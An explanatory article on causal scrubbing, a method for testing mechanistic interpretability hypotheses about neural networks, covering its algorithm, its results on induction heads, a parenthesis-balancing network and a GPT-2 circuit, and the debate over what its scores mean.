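# Causal scrubbing and the debate over how rigorous mechanistic interpretability is

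## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a neural network

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces a behaviour. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts published in December 2022. A researcher writes down which parts of the network matter for the behaviour and what each part computes. A program then runs the network, replacing its internal numbers with numbers it computes on other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should not hurt performance. If performance holds up, that is evidence for the explanation, while a drop is evidence against it. When Redwood's researchers tested well-known explanations this way, some of them found the scores unimpressive, and people in the field still disagree about how to interpret that.

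Causal scrubbing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a neural network into parts a person can understand. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets its weights, the fixed numbers by which it multiplies and adds. On each input, every component outputs further numbers, its activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone with the weights can already account for everything the network does in terms of these numbers. But such an account gives a person no grasp of the principles at work. Researchers therefore look for a simpler algorithm that people can follow and that is faithful, meaning that it matches the real causes of the network's behaviour. Giving the same answers isn't enough, because the network may compute them differently.

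Most networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Many of these layers contain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give the other positions it can read, then adds up the information from them using those weights. Researchers credit some attention heads, called induction heads, with continuing repeated text. If A B appeared earlier, an induction head predicts B after the next A. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can split it into terms and test whether each one matters.

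A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for one behaviour. Olah and colleagues introduced the concept in 2020. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes the underlying conjecture that small subnetworks carry out most of the computation behind a language model's abilities.

### Removing parts and measuring the damage

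Before causal scrubbing, researchers commonly checked an explanation by ablation, in which they disabled some components and measured how much worse the network performed. Neuroscientists similarly infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, for example, concluded that a small network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) relies on a few key frequencies. Setting those frequencies to zero greatly increased the loss, a measure of prediction error, while zeroing random other frequencies had no effect. Researchers at Anthropic removed induction heads and found that models became worse at using the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. Another team studied how the language model GPT-2 picks the right name to finish a sentence. They replaced the activations outside their proposed circuit with averages and checked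 that the circuit could still pick the right name.

Some of these checks were careful, and the modular addition test even had a control. But Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of Redwood's work, that ablation suits claims about which components matter and is little help with claims about what information each one processes. If two researchers agree that a head is essential but disagree about what it computes, removing it won't settle their disagreement.

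The other complaint was that every study used its own kind of evidence. The Anthropic paper on induction heads offered six lines of evidence, from events that coincide during training to the plausibility of the mechanism. To assess such a result, readers have to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth, then rely on their own judgement. Redwood Research called such methods ad hoc and doubted that they would work for larger models, subtler behaviours or bigger research teams. It wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states what a program should do and a tool generates the test cases. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey by researchers outside Redwood, still found that most interpretability studies used ad hoc evaluations.

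### Writing the explanation down

A program can only test an explanation that is stated precisely. The first step is to define the behaviour being explained as the average of some function f over a dataset D. Usually f is the network's loss on one example, which includes the correct answer (the label). The choice of dataset narrows down the behaviour. For instance, a dataset for studying induction could consist of prompts that contain A B somewhere and end in A, with B as the expected next token.

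A hypothesis about that behaviour then has three parts:

- **G**, a graph of the network's own computation. Its nodes are computations and its edges show which outputs feed into which. Researchers may redraw this graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms or merging several steps into one node, as long as it still gives the same result as f on every input in the dataset.
- **I**, a second graph that a person can read. Its nodes usually compute simple features of the input, such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
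- **c**, a correspondence that pairs each node of I with a node of G. No two nodes of I may share a partner, and wherever I has an edge, G must have an edge between the partners.

Any node of G without a partner in I is unimportant for the behaviour, according to the hypothesis.

The correspondence pairs "is the first number greater than 3?" with some component but doesn't specify which activations represent "yes". Causal scrubbing therefore tests a somewhat weaker claim, that if two inputs give the same value at a node of I, the activations they produce at the corresponding node in G should be interchangeable. Redwood Research considered this claim strong enough for a meaningful test but conceded that some wrong hypotheses would pass it.

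### Which swaps a hypothesis allows

In Redwood's toy example, a small network receives three numbers and a label, True or False. Components A, B and C read the numbers, component D reads their outputs, and the loss compares D's output with the label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D computes "A or B". It also says that the third number and component C don't matter.

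Now take two inputs, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both with the label True.

| Component | Value under the hypothesis on (5, 6, 7) | Value on (8, 0, 4) | May their activations be swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first number > 3 | True | True | Yes |
| B: second number > 3 | True | False | No |
| D: A or B | True | True | Yes |
| C | none | none | Yes, with any input |

A's activation on the first input can replace its activation on the second, because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. D's can too, because at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 in each input. B's cannot, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. If D computed "A and B" under the hypothesis, its activation could not be replaced either.

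Causal scrubbing also swaps the numbers that A and B receive. Only the first number is supposed to matter to A, so A's second and third numbers can come from any other input. Likewise, B's first and third numbers can come from any other input, because only the second is supposed to matter to B.

### The algorithm, step by step

Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, in a fixed order:

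1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and start at the output of the network.
2. Look at each component that feeds into the current node. If it has a partner in I, draw another input at random from all those in the dataset that agree with the reference on the value of that partner.
3. Move to that component, make the newly drawn input its reference, and repeat step 2 for whatever feeds into it, down to the input itself.
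4. If a component has no partner in I, give it the activation it has on a completely random input. All the unimportant components feeding the same node share one such input.
5. Compute the output from these replaced activations and record the loss. Do this for many reference inputs and take the average.

Without the sharing rule in step 4, the result would depend on how someone drew the graph, for example on whether a layer of attention heads appears as one node or several.

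One pass through the toy network, with made-up draws, starts from the reference input (5, 6, 7), whose label is True. D feeds the loss and is True on this input under the hypothesis, so D's replacement input can be any whose first or second number exceeds 3. A random draw might give (8, 0, 4), which becomes the reference for everything below D. A is True on this new reference, so A's replacement input must have a first number above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). B is False on it, so B's must have a second number of 3 or less, such as (2, 3, 6). C's can be any input, such as (1, 7, 2). One level further down, A keeps its 4 and receives a random second and third number, while B keeps its 3 and receives a random first and third. D then combines A's output for True, B's output for False and an irrelevant output from C. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs True, which matches the label of (5, 6,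 7).

B is False in this run, although it was True on the original reference input and the table rules out swapping B between these two inputs. This is consistent with the table, which covers swapping B alone with everything else fixed. The full algorithm swapped D first, and B then had to match the input chosen for D.

The example also shows how the test catches mistakes. Suppose A actually passes on the size of the first number, and D uses it. Replacing an 8 with a 4 then changes D's output, and the loss goes up. Removing A would have shown only that A matters.

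A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, which makes the test stricter. In Redwood's experiment with a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, the most detailed hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Because a vague hypothesis allows few swaps and passes easily, Redwood Research suggested starting with broad claims and making them more specific while watching the score. The mixture is as random as the hypothesis allows. Chan and colleagues formally describe it as the maximum-entropy distribution over inputs in which each node of I still receives the combinations of values it receives on ordinary data, with the usual frequencies.

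The algorithm follows every path from the output back to the input separately, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. Redwood's staff acknowledged this problem in the comments under the post. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, still argued in a later review there that a simpler method would not have been enough. He considered the core contribution to be a single number for a whole explanation, and he saw no way to get one without applying every intervention at the same time.

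### Why the replacements come from other inputs

Earlier studies had mostly replaced activations with zeros or averages. Causal scrubbing instead uses resampling ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input from the dataset.

Redwood Research took the claim that a component is irrelevant to a behaviour to mean that the network doesn't depend on any information in the component's activations about the current input. The network may still depend on the activations having their usual range and pattern. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces them with activations from a random other input, which have all the usual properties except the connection with the right answer. A stronger claim, that the rest of the network never uses the activations, would imply that replacing them with enormous numbers has no effect. In practice that wrecks the network, even where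 the component has no bearing on the behaviour.

Replacing activations with zeros or averages instead tests how a slightly different network would perform. If a component's activations all lie on a ring, their average is in the empty middle, at a value that never occurs in an ordinary run, and its effect on later layers is unpredictable. Removing the component this way could even appear to improve the network, if its numerical answers were too low on the test data and the average happens to raise them.

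Replacing an activation with a constant, such as its average, can also hide a real dependence, because later components receive the same signal every time. A resampled activation gives them specific information about the wrong input, so if they rely on it, the model's performance gets worse. Random noise, which causal tracing uses, has a further weakness, since adding it may have no effect where the activations are much larger than the noise.

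This argument seems hard to fault for a single component. It gets weaker when dozens of swaps happen at once, because activations that are each normal can form a combination that no single input would produce.

### From loss to a percentage

The algorithm yields an average loss for the scrubbed model, meaning the network with all these replacements in place. By itself that figure says little, so Redwood's researchers put it on a scale:

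loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss) × 100%

The original loss is the intact network's loss. The baseline is its loss after the labels are shuffled, so that each output is compared with the correct answer to a different example. An explanation under which the output is unrelated to the input scores 0%, and one that exactly preserves the network's average performance scores 100%.

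If the baseline loss is 5, the original loss is 1 and the scrubbed loss is 2, the score is (5 − 2) / (5 − 1), or 75%. The score can also fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. It is 105% if scrubbing happens to help the network and lowers the loss to 0.8, and −25% if scrubbing does more harm than shuffling the labels and raises the loss to 6. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction", so a score of 75% does not mean that someone has understood three quarters of the mechanism. They treat it as an aid for comparing losses.

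The 0% baseline is very low. Networks are often confident, and a confident network with shuffled labels does worse than a guesser who knows only how common each answer is. Redwood's researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, including the confident ones.

Causal scrubbing's developers compared average losses rather than the scrubbed and original outputs on each example, because they thought the stricter comparison would require researchers to explain noise. Even for a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, researchers would have to explain every quirk of the output.

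### Causal abstraction

Before Redwood's post, researchers at Stanford were already developing a closely related approach called causal abstraction. It also pairs a network with a readable algorithm and swaps in activations from other inputs, but it then makes the matching change in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree. In the toy example, one could run the network on (1, 6, 7) and replace B's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4). The matching change turns the algorithm's answer from True to False, and the network's answer should change too. The share of such interventions on which the network and algorithm agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues note that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm and uses it only to choose inputs that agree on a value.

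A reader commenting on Redwood's post asked about adding swaps that should change the behaviour. The reply was that these might push the network so far from its normal operation that even a correct explanation would fail. Neither approach is simply stricter than the other. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared both with a third method in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* and showed that each of the three accepts some explanations that another rejects.

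## What the 2022 tests found about three circuit explanations

Redwood Research published causal scrubbing together with two trial runs, one on induction heads and one on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked at Redwood, later tried the method on a circuit in GPT-2 small that he had helped discover. In all three cases, broad claims about which components matter held up better than detailed claims about what those components do. It is hard to say how much better, because the studies measured their scores against different baselines.

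### Induction heads

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of induction heads, based on attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Suppose a text has already mentioned the name Dursley, which consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model must now predict the "ley" that comes after "Mrs. Durs". A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of the earlier "ley" also holds the information that "urs" came before it. An induction head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the earlier "ley" and copy it.

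Attention heads do this kind of matching with three sets of numbers. The current position supplies a query, representing what to look for. Each position the head can read supplies a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which the head passes on if the match is good. In the standard account, the query comes only from the current token ("urs"), the key only from the previous-token head, and the value only from the token to be copied ("ley").

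Elhage and colleagues called this the "minimal way to create an induction head" and warned that real ones can be more complicated, for example by matching further back. But in the two-layer model they analyzed, they saw only one significant kind of connection between heads in different layers, from the previous-token head to the induction heads' keys. Anthropic later reported that a software bug had caused an error in the diagram behind this observation. Three months after the first paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) said the earlier work had given a "near-complete account" of how such small models function. It was more careful about large models, where it defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random text rather than by a mechanism, and described its evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as correlational.

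Redwood's researchers tested the standard account on their own two-layer model, which had eight heads per layer. They identified two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first by looking at where the heads attend. Their dataset was web text passages ending in a token after which repetition is often a good guide to what comes next. They didn't check whether repetition gave the right answer in each passage, so an explanation also had to cover what determines when the model relies on repetition. The scores were lower on all tokens than on this dataset.

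The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these passages. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with the same heads' outputs on other passages, the loss rose to 0.213, so the heads clearly matter, consistent with the Anthropic papers. All the scores in this experiment are measured relative to the gap between those two losses, which is only 0.053.

Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the gap, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, the three claims recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The model lost nearly two thirds of the benefit it gets from its induction heads when it ran without information that the standard account treats as irrelevant.

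Redwood's researchers said this did not surprise them much. They had also described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the induction heads paper and asked them to guess the score. The guesses were roughly right, though Redwood gave no figures for them. The people they asked evidently didn't think the two-head mechanism was the whole story, even in a very small model.

### What the standard account left out

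The researchers then revised the explanation step by step, using the scores as a guide.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another passage | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
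| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads as they are | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first revision was based on the observation that many first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token. This changes the token's representation predictably, and the induction heads might have adapted to the changed version. The revision therefore gave the induction heads the output of all the first-layer heads, but computed it with attention patterns from a different passage so that the induction heads could not use information about how those patterns vary with the text.

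The second revision allowed for longer matches. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, which is better evidence of a repetition than "urs" alone. When the researchers let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it, the total rose to 76%.

The remaining gap involved three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. Every copy gives a first-layer head the same information, so the head's output is about the same as if it attended only to the current token. But the copies are in different places in each passage, so an attention pattern borrowed from another passage points to the wrong tokens. In the third revision, the researchers let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally, and the score rose to 91%.

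They still preferred the fourth version, which scored 86%. The 91% version lets through everything that the four heads compute, so it explains very little about what they do. The fourth includes a definite claim about three of them, that nothing important would change if they always attended to the current token. It also goes back to testing the previous-token head with a borrowed attention pattern, and the keys account for most of the drop in score. That head doesn't always attend to the previous token; for instance, it often skips over an apostrophe, and at a full stop it attends more to the full stop itself. Adding a rough list of such exceptions brought the score back up to 89%.

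These results count against the "near-complete" claim more than against the original description of a minimal mechanism. They also come from a different network, and Elhage and colleagues had said only that small models often have the simple structure. Variengien argues in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that the two-head mechanism is probably still the best short description of these heads. He would expect it to recover the most loss of any explanation limited to one path each for the queries, keys and values. He also complains that people often attribute the mechanism from the 2021 paper to the heads in large models that the 2022 paper identified by their behaviour. Some evidence suggests that heads in larger models go beyond the simple mechanism too. Saanum (2025) found that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, differ in how they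 choose between several possible matches. Some take into account which tokens came before, much as in Redwood's second revision.

### The parenthesis checker

For the second test, Redwood's researchers used a network they had already explained in unpublished work. It is a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, and it classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On random sequences, it has a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%.

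According to their explanation, the network makes two checks. The count check passes if the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. The position check passes if, from every position to the end, there are at least as many closing parentheses as opening ones. A first-layer head computes the share of opening parentheses from each position to the end, and later components turn these shares into yes-or-no answers. Two heads carry the result of the count check to the output, and a third carries that of the position check.

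There was no published claim to compare the scores with, but the researchers already had a hint that the explanation was incomplete. One of the heads that, according to the explanation, performed only the count check also responded to about half of the sequences that pass the count check but fail the other check.

| What the explanation covers | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
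| Which three heads carry the two checks | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the network makes the count check | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same three heads, plus how it makes the position check | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels (the baseline) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

As expected, the score fell as the claims became more specific. The two detailed explanations had losses of 0.53 and 0.68 separately and 1.22 together, almost exactly the sum.

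The position check was especially hard to pass because the algorithm replaces the information at each of up to 40 positions with information from a different sequence, and a false alarm at any one position can make the network answer "unbalanced". The first version of this claim recovered only 77%. The researchers then noticed that the first-layer head also gives some weight to earlier positions, corrected the formula for the share, and reached 84%.

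Other scores also suggest caution about the high numbers. An early version of the broadest claim left out the condition that the sequence must start with an opening parenthesis, and it still recovered 88%. The researchers could tell that a condition was missing only because the corrected version scored 93%. In another experiment, adding detail to the 77% explanation raised its score to 84%, although a more specific claim should make the test harder to pass. Redwood Research explained that if two terms normally vary together, drawing them from different inputs can cancel out some of their variation. If that variation was hurting the scrubbed model, the explanation looks better than it is.

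### A constant guess scores 87%

Redwood's researchers later acknowledged in a comment that their full explanation does worse than no explanation at all, at least by one simple standard. About 26% of the test sequences are balanced. A program that ignores the parentheses and always answers "26% likely to be balanced" has a loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

This is less than half of the 1.22 that the scrubbed network had under the full explanation. On the scale that gave that explanation 72%, the constant guess scores

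(4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 87%

Every explanation that specifies the position check scores below a program that doesn't use its input. The 88% explanations score above that program by less than the uncertainty in their measured losses, and only the broad 93% claim is clearly better.

The researchers said they should have included this comparison from the start, but they still considered the explanation meaningful. The network's predictions are extremely confident, and they stay confident after scrubbing even when they are wrong, which raises the loss far more than always giving a 26% chance of "balanced" would. The researchers expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs to make them less confident would let it easily beat the constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support this. Under the full explanation, the scrubbed network still classifies 82% of the sequences correctly,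 while always answering "unbalanced" would be right for 74%. That advantage is real but much smaller than "72% recovered" seems to suggest. One commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without a very thorough justification.

### Why 35% and 72% are not comparable

The scores for the parenthesis checker and induction heads aren't directly comparable, because 0% means something different in each study. For the parenthesis checker, it is the loss with shuffled labels, while for induction it is the loss of a model that works normally except for two heads. So a score about twice as high doesn't mean that Redwood understood its parenthesis checker about twice as well as anyone understood induction heads.

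If shuffling the labels in the induction experiment had also given a loss of 4.30 (a number borrowed from the other study for illustration), the standard account of induction heads would have scored 99.2% instead of 35%. But a model with its induction heads scrambled would have scored 98.7%, so the high score would be almost no evidence of how the heads work.

The reverse happens with the parenthesis checker. As a control for their explanation of the count check, the researchers randomly replaced the first-layer head's output, as if the head didn't matter. This recovered 84%, compared with 88% when they respected what the head was supposed to compute. On a scale where the control's 84% is zero and the broad claim's 93% is the maximum, the explanation of the count check scores less than 50%.

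Buck Shlegeris, who was involved in the work, wrote in a comment under Redwood's post that the scores for induction and the parenthesis checker were "numbers like 20% and 50%", which match none of the main published figures.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

The third explanation concerns a real language model, though a small one by current standards. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct completion is "Mary", and the researchers call the task indirect object identification. They proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven groups. Some heads detect that John's name occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from John, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

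Wang and colleagues measured performance by the difference between the model's logits for the two names, which are the scores it gives them before turning them into probabilities. The intact model favoured the right name by 3.56 on average. They then replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages from similar sentences with three unrelated names. This changed the average difference by 0.46, or 13%, and they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

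They did not present this as a complete explanation, partly because a smaller circuit, without some of the heads they knew to be involved, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. Also, when they disabled all the name movers, performance fell by just 5%, because other heads took over the job. They therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random or removed in whole groups. But a search for the worst combinations found sets of heads that produced a difference as large as 3.09. This is also 87% of 3.56, but here a higher number is worse. The paper says that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

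The explanation did predict a weakness in the model. If the circuit finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then adding a sentence that repeats Mary's name should cause more errors. With that sentence added, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers conceded that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the comparison with John's name makes the result fairly good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition.

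Variengien later tested the same circuit with causal scrubbing. He fed in a sentence with the same structure but different random names along every path that the circuit treats as irrelevant. In his first experiment, he let the model's MLP layers, which process each position separately, act anywhere along the circuit's paths, because the paper had made no claims about them. The scrubbed model kept an average difference of 1.85 between the two names, about 50% of the original. In the second experiment, he allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, and the average fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original.

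He suggested two reasons why these scores are so much lower than 87%. First, replacing activations with resampled ones does more damage here than replacing them with averages. Second, causal scrubbing tests individual paths, while the paper's test kept or removed whole heads. In the paper's test, a head in the circuit could still receive useful information by a route the explanation doesn't mention. Causal scrubbing cuts off such routes.

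The results also varied widely between sentences. The standard deviation was 2.13 in both experiments, larger than either average, so the scrubbed model probably preferred the wrong name in quite a few sentences. With 100 sentences, the averages are uncertain by only about 0.2, and the gap between 50% and 87% is much too large to be chance. Averages can also make a circuit look more accurate than it is, because sentences where it overshoots offset sentences where it falls short. According to a later review of the paper, the circuit matches the model much less well when measured by the size of the error on each sentence.

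These percentages use a third zero point, a model with no preference between the two names, so they can't be ranked against those from the other two studies either. Variengien said he didn't really know how to interpret them. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a concise way to describe them. He now had less confidence in the explanation than the 87% had given him, but he didn't strongly question the paper's claims.

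## Whether a low score means an explanation is wrong

In 2023, a few months after Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, Buck Shlegeris commented under the post that his biggest regret about the project was having thought he knew how to interpret the results. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. When the first scores came in, around November 2022, he had considered the explanations seriously incomplete, but by the time he wrote the comment he was much more agnostic. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. The actual scores were lower, so he called the explanations partially correct. He found it plausible both that they were already good enough to help make AI systems safe and that they were so incomplete as to be basically useless.

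### Is the test too strict?

When the method came out, Neel Nanda, co-author of the modular addition study, worried that it "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". One of the developers replied a few months later, in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a March 2023 post in which other researchers looked for the method's errors. The developer argued that anyone who proposes an explanation is in effect predicting that it will pass, so if performance drops, it is hard to see how the explanation could still be true. However, the developer was unsure how bad a middling score is.

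Taken literally, this argument rules out any explanation that scores below 100%, which is stricter than anyone wanted. Redwood's researchers called their own approach inconsistent on this point. They were willing to accept explanations that lose some performance, but their algorithm only swaps activations between inputs on which the explanation gives exactly the same value. If a component tracks a continuous quantity, a researcher might want to swap between inputs where that quantity is nearly equal, but causal scrubbing doesn't allow this. Geiger and colleagues have since formally defined degrees of faithfulness. This gives "partially correct" a precise meaning, but it doesn't settle how faithful an explanation has to be.

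At least one explanation does pass the test. Another researcher commented under Redwood's post that they had checked the explanation of modular addition with a homemade version of causal scrubbing and found that it held up quite well. The network it explains is tiny and does only that one operation, so we can't conclude much about language models from this result.

In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues debated these questions in writing in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt, another of causal scrubbing's developers, and Shlegeris were sceptical of the field, and Nanda was more hopeful. Nanda also made his earlier objection more specific. He argued that some of the lost performance might come from "clumsiness in our ablations", because any replacement disturbs the network a little. Replacing activations with averages changes their overall scale,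 which later steps depend on. Resampled activations can carry odd information. And if one head normally cancels part of another's output, replacing only one of them leaves the other's output uncancelled.

Shlegeris replied that he saw no reason not to treat the error as a sign that the explanation was importantly wrong. The cancelling heads arguably support him, since an explanation that omits one of the two leaves out something the network relies on. The induction results arguably support him too. Redwood's researchers used resampled activations throughout and raised that score from 35% to 86% by adding facts about what the heads read, which is good evidence that missing facts caused most of the shortfall. It isn't conclusive, because a revised explanation that lets more information through also disturbs the network less.

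Greenblatt was open in theory to retraining the rest of the network around an explanation so that it could adjust to the disturbance. He mentioned difficulties but didn't list them. An obvious one is that the retrained parts could learn to supply whatever the explanation left out.

### How much of an induction head is induction?

The debaters disagreed most sharply about induction heads. Shlegeris claimed that induction heads don't exist, if the term means heads that are well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction. He thought this hypothesis might be "less than 1% of an explanation" by his favourite measure, which is the proportion of what is going on that has been explained.

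Nanda found that figure "crazy low" and asked how much of the loss you would recover by replacing the heads with a short program that does strict induction, compared with replacing their outputs by averages. Shlegeris agreed that the program would do far better than 1%, perhaps 10–20%, and Greenblatt thought this about right given the causal scrubbing results. The 10–20% is a guess about a measurable quantity, so it isn't comparable with the 1%, which nobody defined a way to measure. Greenblatt doubted that 1% could be right for small attention-only models, though he allowed that it might be for big ones.

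Nanda also said that the early papers had claimed less than their critics thought. In the first, researchers multiplied out a head's weights and found that one resulting term looked like induction, which does not show that the head does nothing else. In the second, they identified the heads in large models by behaviour alone. This seems a fair defence of what the papers said about individual heads, but it fits less well with the "near-complete account" claim about small models.

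Nanda valued induction heads mainly as evidence that networks aren't completely incomprehensible, as they could have been. He also gave the example of a neuron that fires on French text. Shlegeris answered that the neuron might be doing something inexplicable that happens only in French. Greenblatt added that models probably have many such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job. If you predicted the neuron's activation from the label "French" and subtracted the prediction from the real activation, the remainder would probably contain much of what makes the neuron useful to the model. Nanda agreed with nearly all of this. All three accepted that networks have more structure than chance would produce, but Greenblatt wanted a much higher standard than that.

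Nanda's best example of a well-understood component was an attention head in GPT-2 small that does copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's probability. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing restricted the head to roughly this behaviour and recovered 77% of its effect on the loss over ordinary text. They also looked at random examples from the 5% of cases where the head helped most. After they filtered out the clear instances of copy suppression, most of the remaining examples were variants of it.

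But the 77% score was measured with the head choosing in its usual way which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers kept only the part of the query that they thought mattered for that choice, the score fell to 30–40%. Shlegeris said this was not what he would call a complete explanation, and asked why anyone should treat 50% as a good result. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked in a comment whether the researchers had tried adding random noise to restore the normal amount of variation in the parts of the query they removed. That would help show whether the score dropped because information was missing or because removing it disturbed the query's normal variation.

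### The argument for 99%

Greenblatt argued that an explanation should score about 99%, at least for large models. Most of a language model's gain over a crude baseline comes from things that weak models also learn, such as grammar and common phrases. Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, gets most of the way from such a baseline to GPT-4. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text reduces it to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The baseline in this estimate predicts each token from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. An explanation that scored 90% might therefore cover only abilities that nobody was worried about.

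If GPT-3.5 scores exactly 98% on a scale where GPT-4 scores 100%, an explanation of GPT-4 that scores 99% accounts for half of the difference between the two models. An explanation that scores 90% is 8 points below GPT-3.5, which is four times that difference.

A later review of the GPT-2 name circuit makes the same point with a made-up example. Suppose random guessing on some task gives a loss of 10 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). The model has a loss of 2.1, and the scrubbed model has a loss of 2.6. Then the explanation recovers

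(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) = 7.4 / 7.9 = 93.7%

The scrubbed model's loss of 2.6 earns a score of 93.7%, but a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might achieve the same loss. The full model typically gives the right answer about a 12% chance, and the scrubbed one about 7%. The score is high because random guessing gives the right answer only about a 0.005% chance, so nearly any trained model would score well. If the behaviour of interest exists only in the newest models, an explanation that scores 93.7% may not account for it at all. To score 99%, the scrubbed model would need a loss of about 2.18.

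Nanda called Greenblatt's point compelling but doubted that the figure had to be so high. He thought much of the difference that matters for safety comes from "a few crucial places" where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being slightly better everywhere. He cited a study of much smaller models in which the larger ones did better mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly. If that also holds for GPT-4, researchers could study those places directly and ignore the average over all web text. Conmy similarly argued in a comment that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge explanations on narrow tasks.

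Greenblatt accepted this in principle. He said that GPT-4 solves about 50% of one set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 about 20%. If GPT-4 could still solve 40% using only what an explanation includes, the explanation would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks. But he expected finding such an explanation to be about as hard as reaching 98% on web text, because so many parts of the model contribute to a working program.

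Shlegeris suggested a similar experiment for Nanda's students. They would take a task that small models can't do and look for an explanation that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage. He predicted that they would fail, and Nanda was not very optimistic either. Even a multiple-choice question may draw on factual knowledge spread across many layers. Shlegeris also insisted that a successful explanation must describe what the heads involved do, not just list them.

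Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he became convinced that it needed 99%. He expects models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the debate, said that with existing methods a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to reach 99%, so it no longer simplifies much. He guessed that this is because the models really are messy, while Wentworth guessed that the methods were still primitive. Shah was still optimistic about interpretability, because he wasn't convinced that useful applications require 99%.

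The argument for 99% seems right about what a percentage on general text can show, but it doesn't follow that every use of interpretability needs 99%. The threshold depends on the baseline. A much lower score could be impressive on a task that only the larger model can do.

### Wrong explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing can also be too lenient. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested it on small programs whose workings were known, so it was clear which explanations were right. The method often worked well. For a program that adds four digits in a certain order, the paper tested 24 explanations, one for each possible order, and the loss rose with the number of steps an explanation got wrong. But the paper also constructed wrong explanations that got perfect scores.

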